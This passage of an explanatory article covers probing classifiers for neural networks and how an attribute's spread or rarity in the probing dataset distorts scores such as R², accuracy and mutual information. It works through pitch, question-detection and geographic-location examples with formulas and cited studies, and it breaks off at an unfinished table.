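# Checking that a probing dataset varies enough to show what a neural network encodes

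## What does it mean for a network to encode an attribute, and how is it tested?

Probing tests what information a neural network carries in its internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A researcher feeds the network inputs labeled for some property, records the activations, and trains a small separate model to predict the property from them. The researcher usually concludes that the network encodes the property if the small model predicts it well, and that the network does not if the predictions are poor. Both conclusions depend on the inputs as well as on the network.

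Suppose a researcher plays a few thousand recordings to a network that processes speech. Each recording has a label giving the pitch of the voice, and the researcher tries to predict pitch from the activations at some layer. The predictions are no better than guessing the average pitch every time. Perhaps the network discards pitch. But the score would be the same if the recordings all came from similar voices reading in a monotone, because nearly every label would be close to 120 Hz and the activations would have almost no differences in pitch to reflect.

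One way to tell them apart is to look for another layer where the same recordings give a high score. Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, tested every layer of Gemma-4-12B, a Google language model that takes in raw audio. They predicted the logarithm of the fundamental frequency, or F0, the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, which listeners hear as pitch. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the mean and 1 is perfect, the score was −0.02 at the embedding layer, where audio enters the network. It was 0.93 at layer 4 and 0.24 at layer 48, the last. The recordings and labels were the same each time, so a lack of variation in pitch cannot explain the −0.02. (Pitch is probably not missing from the embedding layer either, for a reason that comes up below.)

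### The parts of a probing experiment

The **representation**, Z, is the vector of activations, or the discrete tokens, that a network produces for an input at a chosen layer. For example, Gemma-4-12B produces a vector of 3,840 numbers at each layer for every 40 milliseconds of audio. The **attribute**, A, is the property in question, such as pitch, verb tense or the truth of a statement. Z **encodes** A if Z changes systematically with A, so that one can at least partly recover A from Z.

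A **probe** is a small model that learns to predict A from Z while the network stays fixed. Many probes are linear, so their prediction is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Others have one or two hidden layers and can learn more complicated relationships. The **probing dataset** is the set of labelled inputs used to train and test the probe. It is usually quite different from the network's training data.

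The attribute needs an exact definition, because a small change in the definition can change the probing result. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) probed two speech models, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, for pitch. They defined pitch both as F0 in hertz and as whether a moment of speech lay above or below that speaker's own median. The probes recovered F0 in hertz best from the lowest layer, and speaker-relative pitch best from the middle layers.

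Researchers fit the probe on one part of the dataset, the training split, and score it on another, the test split, because a probe could otherwise do well by memorising its examples. Even then, if the same speaker appears in both splits, a probe can learn to recognise the voice and recall its typical pitch. Tanibata and colleagues therefore reserved 6 of their 20 speakers for testing. Rahul and colleagues divided their data into five parts, or folds, with no speaker in more than one, tested on each fold in turn and averaged the results.

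### Accuracy, R² and mutual information

For categories, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly. Accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) found that their probes reached just over 65% on grammatical attributes of Latin words. Always guessing the most common value also gave 65%, and they estimated that the probe had extracted roughly zero information.

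For numbers the usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the probe) / (variance of A in the test set)

Suppose pitch in the test set has a standard deviation of 40 Hz, and so a variance of 1,600, and the probe's mean squared error is 400. Then R² is 1 − 400/1,600 = 0.75. A probe that always predicts the test mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The variance of A is in the denominator, so R² depends on how widely A varies across the researcher's examples. Sampling only a narrow range of A lowers R², an effect statisticians call *range restriction*.

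Mutual information measures the same kind of thing in bits. It starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about A before anyone looks at Z:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the proportion of examples with the value a. Two equally common values give 1 bit. A 90/10 split gives 0.47 bits, a 99/1 split gives 0.08, and an attribute that never varies gives 0. (The speaker-relative pitch label of Tanibata and colleagues has close to 1 bit by construction, because a median cuts each speaker's data in half.) The conditional entropy H(A|Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known, and mutual information is the difference:

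I(A;Z) = H(A) − H(A|Z)

When the attribute is categorical, H(A|Z) cannot be negative, so I(A;Z) cannot exceed H(A). In the dataset with the 99/1 split, I(A;Z) is therefore at most about 0.08 bits, even if the network encodes the attribute perfectly.

H(A|Z) depends on the true probability of each value given each activation vector, which nobody knows. A probe supplies its own estimate of those probabilities. Its cross-entropy is the average, over test examples, of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show how the two are related:

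cross-entropy = H(A|Z) + average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's

The KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is never negative. So the cross-entropy is at least as large as H(A|Z), and subtracting it from H(A) gives a lower bound:

I(A;Z) ≥ H(A) − cross-entropy

We can estimate H(A) from the label counts, so we can measure the whole right-hand side, up to the sampling error of a finite test set. Pimentel and colleagues applied this to parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) in BERT, a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence. In English, H(A) was 3.61 bits and the probe's cross-entropy was 0.23 bits, so BERT's vectors hold at least about 3.38 bits of information about part of speech, or 94% of H(A).

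This estimate is only a lower bound, though. For Basque, the same calculation gave 2.81 bits for BERT and 2.88 for fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. BERT's vectors cannot contain less information than fastText's, provided that no two are identical, because each then determines the word and hence its fastText vector. The estimate for BERT was lower because it fell further below the true value than the estimate for fastText did.

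### What a limited probe can recover

A network computes its representation Z from its input, so by the data-processing inequality, Z cannot hold more information about an attribute A than the input does. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that if every sentence gets its own distinct set of vectors, BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the raw sentence, so a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about BERT.

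Real probes are imperfect, and they measure something narrower. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of an intercepted message in code. In Shannon's sense, the message contains the enemy's plans because unlimited computation could decipher it, but a reader without the key learns nothing. They define **usable information** as the drop in uncertainty about A that a given family of models can achieve by looking at Z. If the family includes every possible model, usable information equals mutual information. For linear probes with squared error, it equals R² times the variance of A. In the pitch example, that is 0.75 × 1,600 = 1,200, the amount by which the probe reduces the squared error. If A doesn't vary, usable information is zero for every network.

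Usable information can grow from one layer to the next, even though total information cannot, because processing can make existing information easier to use. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features of datasets. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, saw this in XLS-R, a multilingual speech model. A linear probe's estimate of the information about which word was spoken peaked in the middle layers. When they instead trained all the remaining layers of the network as the probe, the estimates were higher throughout, so the early layers had held the information in a form that a linear probe could not extract.

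The same is probably true of pitch at the embedding layer of Gemma-4-12B. That layer is a linear map from 640 audio samples to 3,840 numbers, which is enough to keep every sample. The samples cover 40 milliseconds, in which a voice at 100 Hz completes four cycles, so a nonlinear calculation could very likely recover the pitch. By layer 4 the network has done much of that calculation, and may also have drawn on earlier frames, so a weighted sum is enough to recover it. The −0.02 is therefore good evidence that pitch is not linearly readable at the embedding layer, though it is poor evidence that the information is absent.

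A shortage of training examples also limits a probe. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines a version of mutual information that accounts for the amount of data, and in this version, too, processing can increase the information about A.

### Three meanings of "variance"

Papers on probing use the word "variance" for three different quantities, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

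*Attribute variation* is the spread of A in the probing dataset, measured by variance if A is numerical and by entropy if A is categorical. It depends only on the labels, so a researcher can calculate it before running the network.

*Share of activation variance* is how much of the variation in Z is associated with A. It can be tiny even for an attribute that the network represents well. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two yes-or-no features of its input, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network got both right on new examples, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the activation variance and the hard one only about 5%. The network classified both features linearly from that layer, so a linear probe could in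 principle recover either without error. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, showed the easy feature clearly and the hard one barely at all.

Probe scores are therefore a poor guide to this share. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that probes on wav2vec 2.0 recovered speaker identity with 94.5% balanced accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3%, but these figures do not show which of the two accounts for more of the activations. To measure that, the paper reverses the procedure and reconstructs the activations from the attributes.

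*Sampling error* is how much a score would change if the researcher drew a different sample. Rahul and colleagues' R² for pitch at layer 4 had a standard deviation of 0.009 across the five folds. Their best score for a speaker's dialect region, 0.25 on a measure of classification performance called macro-F1, had a standard deviation of 0.023. More recordings of the same kind would make such scores vary less from sample to sample, but would not change the spread of pitch in the dataset.

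### Encoding an attribute and using it

A network can encode an attribute without using it. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) built a probe with the same structure as an attention head, the component that a language model uses to combine information from different words. They estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree, and their probe extracted 28.0 of those bits from BERT. But the weights computed by BERT's own attention heads did not look much like syntax trees. So BERT could use the information, but it remained unclear whether it does.

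To test whether a network uses an attribute it encodes, researchers have to intervene on the activations and observe the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) does this with a probe that reads true or false from the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study breaks the activations into many separate features and ranks them by how closely they align with the probe, then by how sensitive the model's behaviour is to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones. This is one probe on one model, but it shows that the features a probe relies on can differ greatly from those that affect the model's behaviour. Even a well-varied probing dataset can therefore only help show what a network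 encodes, not whether the network uses it.

### From a score to a conclusion

Researchers then infer from a high score that the network encodes A, and from a low score that it does not. Both inferences go back to the early years of the method, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. The paper also quotes later work that makes each inference explicitly. Conneau and colleagues took a classifier's success to mean that the network was storing readable information about tense. Hupkes and colleagues wrote that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state".

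Belinkov's survey mostly covers later criticisms of probing. A score of 87.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline, and probes can extract a good deal even from networks with random weights. A powerful probe may learn the task by itself, which led Hewitt and Liang to propose control tasks, where the probe has to predict random labels. Good probe performance also does not establish that the network uses the attribute. Researchers have to choose the attribute in advance, so they can miss others that the network encodes. The survey has little on the probing dataset, though Belinkov notes that the effect of its size and composition was "not well studied" and calls for more careful work.

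Five years later, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the two inferences differently in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. They consider it proper to use a probe to establish that information is present, though they warn that the probe may be detecting something that merely goes along with the attribute. They list concluding from low accuracy that a property is not encoded as an improper use. They say a low score could mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough to extract it. A third possible explanation is that the attribute hardly varies in the dataset.

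## Why can an encoded attribute score near zero when it hardly varies?

A probe score depends on how much of the variation in an attribute A the probe can recover from the representation Z. If A hardly varies in the probing dataset, there is little variation to recover, so the score can be close to zero even when Z follows A closely.

I(A;Z) cannot exceed H(A), so even a perfect encoding of a yes-or-no attribute carries only 0.08 bits when the attribute is true of 1% of examples, compared with 1 bit when it is true of 50%.

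Noise lowers the figure further. Suppose that one activation in a language model is 1 for questions and 0 for other sentences, except that it has the wrong value for 10% of each. These four datasets differ only in their share of questions:

| Share of questions | H(A), bits | I(A;Z), bits | I(A;Z) / H(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.025 | 0.31 |
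| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.0025 | 0.22 |

With 1% questions, a researcher would measure about 0.025 bits and might well dismiss an activation that is right nine times out of ten.

### Pitch with a fixed amount of noise

For a numerical attribute, take the pitch of a voice in hertz, and suppose that one direction in the activations follows it with some error:

Z = A + noise

The noise has a standard deviation σn of 10 Hz at every pitch. Most networks give the same output each time for the same input, so "noise" here means everything other than pitch that moves Z in this direction, such as loudness or the choice of vowel. The standard deviation of pitch in the dataset is σA, which we call its *spread*.

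The best linear prediction of A starts from the mean pitch and adds a fraction k of Z's deviation from that mean, where

k = σA² / (σA² + σn²)

The fraction is below 1 because part of any deviation in Z is noise. The mean squared error of this prediction is σA²σn² / (σA² + σn²). Dividing by the variance of A and subtracting from 1 gives

R² = σA² / (σA² + σn²)

If pitch and noise both follow a normal distribution, the mutual information is

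I(A;Z) = ½ log₂(1 + σA²/σn²)

Both formulas depend only on the ratio of σA to σn. Here are the results for four datasets, with the noise at 10 Hz throughout:

| Spread of pitch | R², probe retrained on each dataset | Bits | Typical error of that probe | R², fixed readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Hz | 0.96 | 2.35 | 9.8 Hz | 0.96 |
| 20 Hz | 0.80 | 1.16 | 8.9 Hz | 0.75 |
| 10 Hz | 0.50 | 0.50 | 7.1 Hz | 0 |
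| 5 Hz | 0.20 | 0.16 | 4.5 Hz | −3 |

So when the spread of pitch falls from 50 Hz to 5 Hz, R² falls from 0.96 to 0.20 and the information drops from 2.35 bits to 0.16, with no change in how the network encodes pitch. Two voices picked at random differ by 56 Hz on average at the wider spread, and noise of 10 Hz rarely changes which of them looks higher. At the narrower spread they differ by less than 6 Hz on average, so the same noise often reverses their order.

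This is a standard result in regression. Shalizi (2015), in *F-Tests, R2, and Other Distractions*, derives an equivalent formula and shows that R² can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 for the same model and the same noise, depending on the range of the data. Shalizi accepts comparisons of R² only between models that predict the same variable on the same dataset. By that standard, R² for pitch can be compared between layers of one network on one set of recordings, but not between one network on audiobooks and another on telephone calls.

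### Scores below zero

The second column of the table assumes that the researcher trains a new probe on each dataset, but researchers often train a probe once and then test it on different data. The last column is for a fixed readout that takes Z as its prediction of pitch, so its typical error is always 10 Hz. Its R² is 1 − 100/σA², which is 0.96 for a spread of 50 Hz, 0 for 10 Hz and −3 for 5 Hz. A probe trained on the dataset with the 50 Hz spread would behave almost identically, since its k is 0.96.

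An R² of −3 means that the mean squared error is four times the variance of pitch, so predicting the mean for every voice would be more accurate. But the predictions still have a correlation of 0.45 with the true pitch. The network can therefore encode pitch even when R² is negative, and in this example the encoding is exactly as good as the one that scored 0.96.

R² has no lower limit. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of robot-control models, uses linear probes to predict the positions of a robot's wrist and the object it is handling. The study notes that the error can be much larger than the variance when a probe extrapolates, so it reports any score below −1 as −1 and discloses this. The cutoff keeps the tables readable, but a score of −1 could stand for −1.1 or −50, and the reader cannot tell whether the error was large or the variance small.

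In real data, a narrow test set usually also has a different mean from the training set, which lowers R² further. In *Mind the gap*, de Lange, Anatürk and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict age from brain scans of people aged 45 to 82 in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, then tested it on progressively narrower age groups. Their means and standard deviations imply an R² of about 0.50 on the full range and about −3.4 on people aged 65 to 82. The model underestimated the older group's ages by 6.4 years on average because it had learned to predict values close to the training mean. Correcting for this average error raises R² to about −0.4. So the narrower range accounts for roughly the fall from 0.50 to −0.4, and the shift in the mean accounts for the rest.

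### Training on a narrow range and testing on a wide one

The opposite mismatch, training on a narrow range and testing on a wide one, also lowers the score. A probe trained on voices with a spread of 5 Hz has a k of 0.2, so it shrinks every deviation in Z to a fifth of its size, which is the best choice when most of the deviation is noise. But on a test set with a spread of 50 Hz, if a voice is 100 Hz above the mean, the probe will place it only about 20 Hz above. Its typical error is 40 Hz and its R² is 0.36, whereas a probe trained on the wide range would score 0.96.

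The correlation between predicted and true pitch is 0.98 for both probes because multiplying every deviation by the same constant doesn't change a correlation. A high correlation with a low R² therefore suggests that Z encodes the attribute but the probe has learned the wrong scale or average.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports something similar, though less clear-cut. The study probed small networks for how deeply nested each position was in a sequence of brackets. On test sequences like those used for training, where the mean depth was about 1, the correlation was 0.67 and R² was 0.44. On sequences with a mean depth of about 5, the correlation was 0.38 and R² was −1.00. The mean squared error rose from 0.60 in the first set to 16.14 in the second, which, given the R² values, implies that the variance of depth rose from about 1 to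 about 8. A lack of variation therefore cannot explain the negative score.

The study uses correlation as its main measure because correlation does not depend on scale. That makes sense for testing whether the network encodes depth at all. But a constant error of any size does not change correlation, and a narrow range lowers both correlation and R². In the pitch example, correlation falls from 0.98 to 0.45 as the spread shrinks from 50 Hz to 5 Hz.

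### Giving the error in natural units

A simple precaution is to report the probe's error in the units of the attribute, such as hertz or years. Clay Ford of the University of Virginia Library showed why in 2015 with simulated data. Ford generated y from x twice using the same slope and noise, first with x running from 1 to 10 and then from 1 to 2. R² dropped from 0.94 to 0.15, while the mean squared error was 0.65 both times.

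The error is less constant in probing. Ford's noise was in the variable being predicted, but in the pitch example the noise is in Z, so a probe retrained on a narrow range can reduce its error by predicting values near the mean. That is why the typical error in the table falls from 9.8 Hz to 4.5 Hz. A small error on a narrow dataset may therefore mean only that the values in it are similar.

de Lange and colleagues found this too. Their model for the UK Biobank had an R² of 0.53 and a typical error of 5.2 years. Their model for a Cambridge dataset with ages from 18 to 87 had a higher R², 0.75, but also a larger error, 9.1 years. Neither figure alone shows which model was better. The standard deviation of age was 7.5 years in the UK Biobank and 18.4 in the Cambridge data, so someone who guessed the mean age for every UK Biobank participant would have had a smaller typical error than the Cambridge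 model did.

The spread of the attribute should therefore appear next to the error. If the simple noise model holds and the probe was trained on data with the same spread, the spread and R² together are enough to recover the noise:

σn² = σA² (1 − R²) / R²

For the narrowest pitch dataset, this gives a noise variance of 25 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 100, or a standard deviation of 10 Hz. The other three datasets also give 10 Hz. Noise in the attribute's own units is a better basis for comparing datasets than R² or the raw error.

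### Correcting a score for range restriction

Psychologists have dealt with range restriction for much longer than neural network researchers have. For instance, a medical school admits the applicants with the highest scores on an entrance test, then finds that its students' test scores barely correlate with their grades. It would be wrong to conclude that the test is useless, because low-scoring applicants are missing from the data. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* notes that the psychologist Cyril Burt called this mistake a "time-honoured fallacy" more than half a century ago, and that many studies still report the uncorrected correlations.

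The usual correction comes from the psychologist Robert Thorndike. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give it in a form equivalent to this:

ρ = u r / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)), where u = S/s

Here r is the correlation in the narrow sample, s is the standard deviation in that sample, S is the standard deviation in the full population, and ρ is the estimated correlation in the population.

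In the narrowest pitch dataset, the retrained probe's R² was 0.20, so r is 0.447. For a spread of 50 Hz, u = 50/5 = 10, and the estimated correlation is ρ = 4.47/√(1 + 0.2 × 99) = 4.47/4.56 = 0.98. This gives ρ² = 0.96, which matches the first row of the table. The formula requires a correlation, and the fixed readout's R² of −3 can't be converted to one by taking its square root because it is negative. A researcher would need to calculate the correlation between that readout's predictions and the true pitches separately.

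The formula assumes that the relationship between A and Z is linear and that the noise is the same at every value of A. The pitch example satisfies both assumptions by construction. The formula also applies only where the selection was on A itself. If a researcher selected recordings by the speaker's age, and this narrowed the range of pitch, the selection was indirect. Thorndike has a second formula for that case, which also uses the correlations of the selection variable with A and Z. *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* uses a multivariate version for selection on several variables, as when a university considers both school grades and test scores. Earlier work had found this version to be considerably more accurate.

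Correction is routine in psychological testing, and there are good reasons for more caution with it in probing.

The most serious problem with correcting for a narrow range is that nobody has observed the network outside it. A speech model might follow pitch closely between 110 and 130 Hz and poorly at 300 Hz, or the reverse. The correction formula assumes that the same linear relationship and noise level hold where the dataset has no examples. Pfaffel and colleagues cite evidence that corrected correlations in psychology are usually closer to the truth than uncorrected ones, even when the assumptions don't fully hold. That evidence comes from tests and job performance, and it may not carry over to network activations.

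The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 examples and no encoding, r could easily come out at 0.06 by chance. If u is 10, the formula turns 0.06 into about 0.5. More examples would reduce this error, and a later section covers how many are necessary. Shalizi points out that when a test with little statistical power finds nothing, there may be no signal, or the test may have been unable to detect one. Correcting r doesn't settle which. Pfaffel and colleagues note that the correction is more accurate when selection is less severe and the correlation is stronger, so it is less accurate in the cases where a researcher most needs it.

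The corrected score also depends on the choice of S. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* criticises corrections in research on intelligence tests partly because few of the original studies reported how restricted their samples were, and because it is hard to identify the right reference population. People who doubt their abilities may never apply for a job, so even the full set of applicants is a selected group. In probing, the population might be all human voices, all the voices in the network's training data, or all those it will meet in use, and each has a different S. Researchers who report a corrected score should state which population they used.

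Thorndike's formulas are for numerical outcomes. When Pfaffel and colleagues simulated a yes-or-no outcome, they got more accurate estimates by treating the unselected cases as missing data and filling them in repeatedly with a statistical model.

For these reasons, a corrected score is best treated as a rough estimate of the score a probe might get on a dataset where the attribute varies more. It can justify collecting that dataset, but it is weak evidence that the network encodes the attribute.

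### Why dividing by the entropy is not enough

For a categorical attribute, one remedy is to divide I(A;Z) by H(A). Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, recommend this ratio for neural recordings and call it sensitivity. They argue that the important quantity is the proportion of uncertainty about a feature that the neural response removes, and that the absolute number of bits is not very useful.

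A perfect encoding has a ratio of 1 whether questions make up 50% of the dataset or 1%, but a noisy encoding's ratio falls as questions become rarer. In the first table above, the same activation with the same 10% error rate has a ratio of 0.53 when half the sentences are questions, 0.31 when 1% are, and 0.22 when 0.1% are. When 1% of sentences are questions, only about 8% of the sentences for which the activation is 1 are questions. As questions become rarer still, the information shrinks faster than the entropy, so the ratio slowly approaches zero.

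The ratio is also hard to estimate when H(A) is small. An error of 0.02 bits in I(A;Z) changes the ratio by 0.02 in the balanced dataset and by 0.25 in the one with 1% questions. If the attribute never varies, I(A;Z) and H(A) are both zero, so the ratio is undefined.

The entropy of a continuous numerical attribute can be negative and depends on the attribute's units, so pitch has a different entropy in hertz than in kilohertz. Pohl and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio has no simple equivalent for continuous variables.

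### Channel capacity

A different approach is to ask how much information Z could carry about A if A varied as informatively as possible. This is the **channel capacity**:

C = max I(A;Z), over all distributions of A within a permitted range

The noisy activation for questions has a capacity of 0.53 bits, which it reaches when half the sentences are questions. In the pitch example, the capacity is 2.35 bits if we permit only distributions with a spread of up to 50 Hz. These capacities depend on how Z responds to each value of A and on the permitted range, but not on how often each value occurs in a dataset.

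The idea comes from Claude Shannon's work on communication in the 1940s, and neuroscientists soon adopted it. In 1952 Donald MacKay and Warren McCulloch estimated the most information one neuron could pass to another. Pohl and colleagues describe a related practice, called coding efficiency, which compares the information a neuron's spikes carry about a stimulus with the entropy of the spikes, which is the most they could carry. Neuroscientists can often choose the stimuli, so they are used to treating the distribution of A as part of the experimental design.

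Calculating capacity still requires varied data, because a researcher has to know how Z behaves across the whole permitted range, and a dataset of voices between 110 and 130 Hz has no examples from most of that range. The researcher also has to choose the range, and a wider one gives a higher capacity. But capacity gives a precise version of the question that most researchers seem to be asking in probing studies, which is whether the network's activations would differ if the attribute did.

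If an attribute rarely varies among the inputs a network actually receives, a score near zero is in one sense correct. For example, if 1% of a chatbot's inputs are questions, even a perfect encoding of whether an input is a question carries only 0.08 bits per input on average. This is the right figure for someone who wants to know how much the encoding contributes on an ordinary input.

But that average covers very different inputs. A perfect encoding gives 6.6 bits when the input is a question, which is rare, and about 0.01 bits otherwise. A smoke alarm has a similarly low average because smoke is rare, even though the alarm can detect it. A dataset that reproduces natural frequencies is therefore a poor way to test whether Z distinguishes questions from other sentences, because the score also depends on how often questions occur. Pohl and colleagues also warn of the opposite risk, that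 a controlled experiment may hide relationships that exist in natural environments or create ones that do not. So a researcher should state which distribution the score refers to.

### Places in the world, the United States and New York

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) reports probe scores that fall steeply as the geographic range narrows. Gurnee and Tegmark gave place names to Meta's Llama-2 language models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token of its name. They trained separate probes for three datasets: 39,585 places from around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, R² was 0.911 for the world, 0.864 for the United States and 0.359 for New York City. For the smallest, with 7 billion, it was 0.881,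 0.799 and 0.219.

Gurnee and Tegmark expected New York to score lowest, because most of the places in that dataset are relatively obscure. The world dataset included only places whose Wikipedia article had at least 5,000 views over three years, whereas the New York places came from a city government list that includes schools, bridges and public housing. Nonlinear encoding seems a less likely explanation, because probes with a hidden layer did no better on New York than linear ones. Ambiguous names like "City Hall" were probably not the cause either, because adding a prompt to indicate that the place was in New York made little difference.

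Range restriction is another possible explanation, since New York is tiny compared with the world. To see how much it could explain, we need the prediction errors as distances. Gurnee and Tegmark chose not to rely on absolute error because a 500 km mistake matters much more on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia, but we can estimate it from R² and the rough size of each area. Suppose the places have a spread, combining both directions, of about 6,000 km for the world, 1,400 km for the United States and 12 km for New York. These figures are approximate, and treating the globe as flat adds to the error, but the result does not depend on the details.

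| Dataset | R² of Gurnee and Tegmark, largest model | Rough spread | Typical error | Implied noise | R² if the noise were the same as in the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.911 | 6,000 km | 1,800 km | 1,900 km | – |
| United States | 0.864 | 1,400 km | 520 km | 560 km | 0.36 |
| New York City | 0.359 | 12 km | 10 km | 16 km | 0.0005 |

The last column gives the prediction from range restriction alone. If the activations encoded the locations of American places with the same noise as those of places worldwide, R² for the United States would have been about 0.36, but the actual score was 0.864. If they encoded the locations of places in New York with the noise of the American dataset, R² for New York would have been almost zero. Range restriction could therefore explain a much larger fall than the one observed, and the New York score is surprisingly high.

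In kilometres, the implied noise for New York is about 35 times smaller than for the United States, so the low score does not show that Llama-2 locates places in New York less precisely than places elsewhere. However, the typical error of 10 km is not impressive, because always guessing the centre of the dataset would give an error of 12 km.

The probes for New York may also be picking up something other than a map. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) got an R² of 0.33 for New York from the spelling of the place names alone, without any language model. Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether their probes could locate places in a borough absent from the training data. For each place, they measured the proportion of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing would give 0.5. This error was 0.262 for boroughs in the training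 data and 0.433 for absent ones, so most of the probes' success depended on having seen examples from the same borough.

A narrow range may also lower scores at the scale of the world. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reanalysed the world dataset by subtracting each country's average position and correlating what remained. The language models were much better at putting places in the right country than at ordering them within it. Barenholtz takes this as a sign that the probes rely on coarse associations between words and countries. That may well be right, but the weak correlation within countries could also come from the narrower range left after subtracting the averages. In a country where places have a spread of 400 km, noise of 1,900 km would reduce the correlation to about 0.2 even if the model did represent position continuously.

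*GPSBench* (2026) provides other evidence that fine-scale knowledge is weaker. It gave language models coordinates and asked them directly for the place. The models usually named the right country and province but often gave a larger city nearby instead of the correct one. For the coordinates of Emure-Ekiti in Nigeria, GPT-4.1 answered Akure, the state capital, roughly 35 km away. An error that large would have almost no effect on R² for a dataset of the whole world, but it would be about three times the spread of the New York dataset.

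Comparing models within a single city avoids the problem of range. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) probed several models for the coordinates of places in Los Angeles and reported the error instead of R². Models trained on location had lower errors than those that were not, and the spread of the places cannot explain the difference because the places were the same for every model.

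A researcher could separate range restriction from the other explanations by taking one probe and one set of places and calculating the probe's error and correlation within smaller and smaller regions. If the error in kilometres stayed constant while the correlation fell, range restriction would be enough to explain the fall. Gurnee and Tegmark's three datasets cannot show this because the probe, the kind of place and how famous the places are all change along with the range.

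## How can a dataset with little variation make a probe look successful?

A lack of variation can also make a score misleadingly high. Suppose 1% of the sentences in a test set are questions. A probe that ignores the activations and always answers "not a question" is right for 99% of the sentences. It has extracted no information about which sentences are questions, and it would score 99% on any network, including one with random weights.

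The **majority-class baseline** is the score from always guessing the most common value, and it can be much higher than chance. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested whether GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, encodes whether two phrases in a sentence refer to the same thing. Random guessing scores 50%, but always choosing the more common answer scores 78.33%. A linear probe reached 81.21%, which is 31 points above chance but only 3 above the baseline. When they reset GPT-2's weights to random values, all three of their probing methods scored exactly 78.33%.

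In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) probed five versions of a vision-language model for the answers to 191 multiple-choice questions. They gave chance as 25% because there were four options. But the correct answer was A for 71 of the questions, so always answering A, without using the activations, would score 37%. At one of the two positions they probed, the probes for four of the five versions scored between 32.5% and 35.6%, which is above 25% but below 37%. They had already concluded that a probe could not read the answer at that position, and the correct baseline strengthens that conclusion.

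### Predicting a constant perfectly

With a numerical attribute, the equivalent mistake is to report a small error without the spread. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, give an extreme example. Let Z be a whole number from 1 to 10, with each equally likely, and compare two attributes:

- A₁ is always 0.
- A₂ equals Z half the time, at random, and is 0 otherwise.

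A probe can predict A₁ from Z with no error. The lowest mean squared error it can reach for A₂ is 9.6, by predicting Z/2. Judged by error alone, Z seems to contain much more information about A₁ than about A₂.

The mutual information is the other way round. A₁ has no uncertainty for Z to reduce, so I(A₁;Z) is 0 bits. A₂ is 0 with probability 50% and takes each value from 1 to 10 with probability 5%, so its entropy is 2.66 bits. Once Z is known, the only uncertainty left is whether A₂ copied it, which is 1 bit. I(A₂;Z) is therefore 1.66 bits. (Ustaomeroglu and colleagues state the example for a continuous number between 0 and 10. The information would then be infinite, because half the time A₂ would match Z to every decimal place.)

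Comparing accuracy with the majority-class baseline does not help here, because no probe can predict A₂ correctly more than half the time, and always guessing 0 does equally well. R² is 0.18, which shows that there is some information about A₂ to find. Cross-entropy measures all of that information, because an ideal probe has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, while the entropy of A₂ is 2.66 bits.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use the example to argue for replacing probes with estimates of the mutual information between compressed summaries of a network's activations. But the example is an argument against raw error, and reporting R² or the information bound is an easier fix. For A₁, R² is zero divided by zero and the bound is 0 bits, so neither makes the probe look successful.

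They also object that usable information, when measured by squared error, depends on the attribute's units. In the earlier pitch example, it was 1,200 in squared hertz but would be 0.0012 in squared kilohertz, while R² would be the same with either unit.

### Choosing a score when one value is rare

Take the noisy activation for questions from the previous section, which is wrong 10% of the time. In 10,000 sentences, 1% of them questions, the counts are:

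| | Activation is 1 | Activation is 0 |
|---|---|---|
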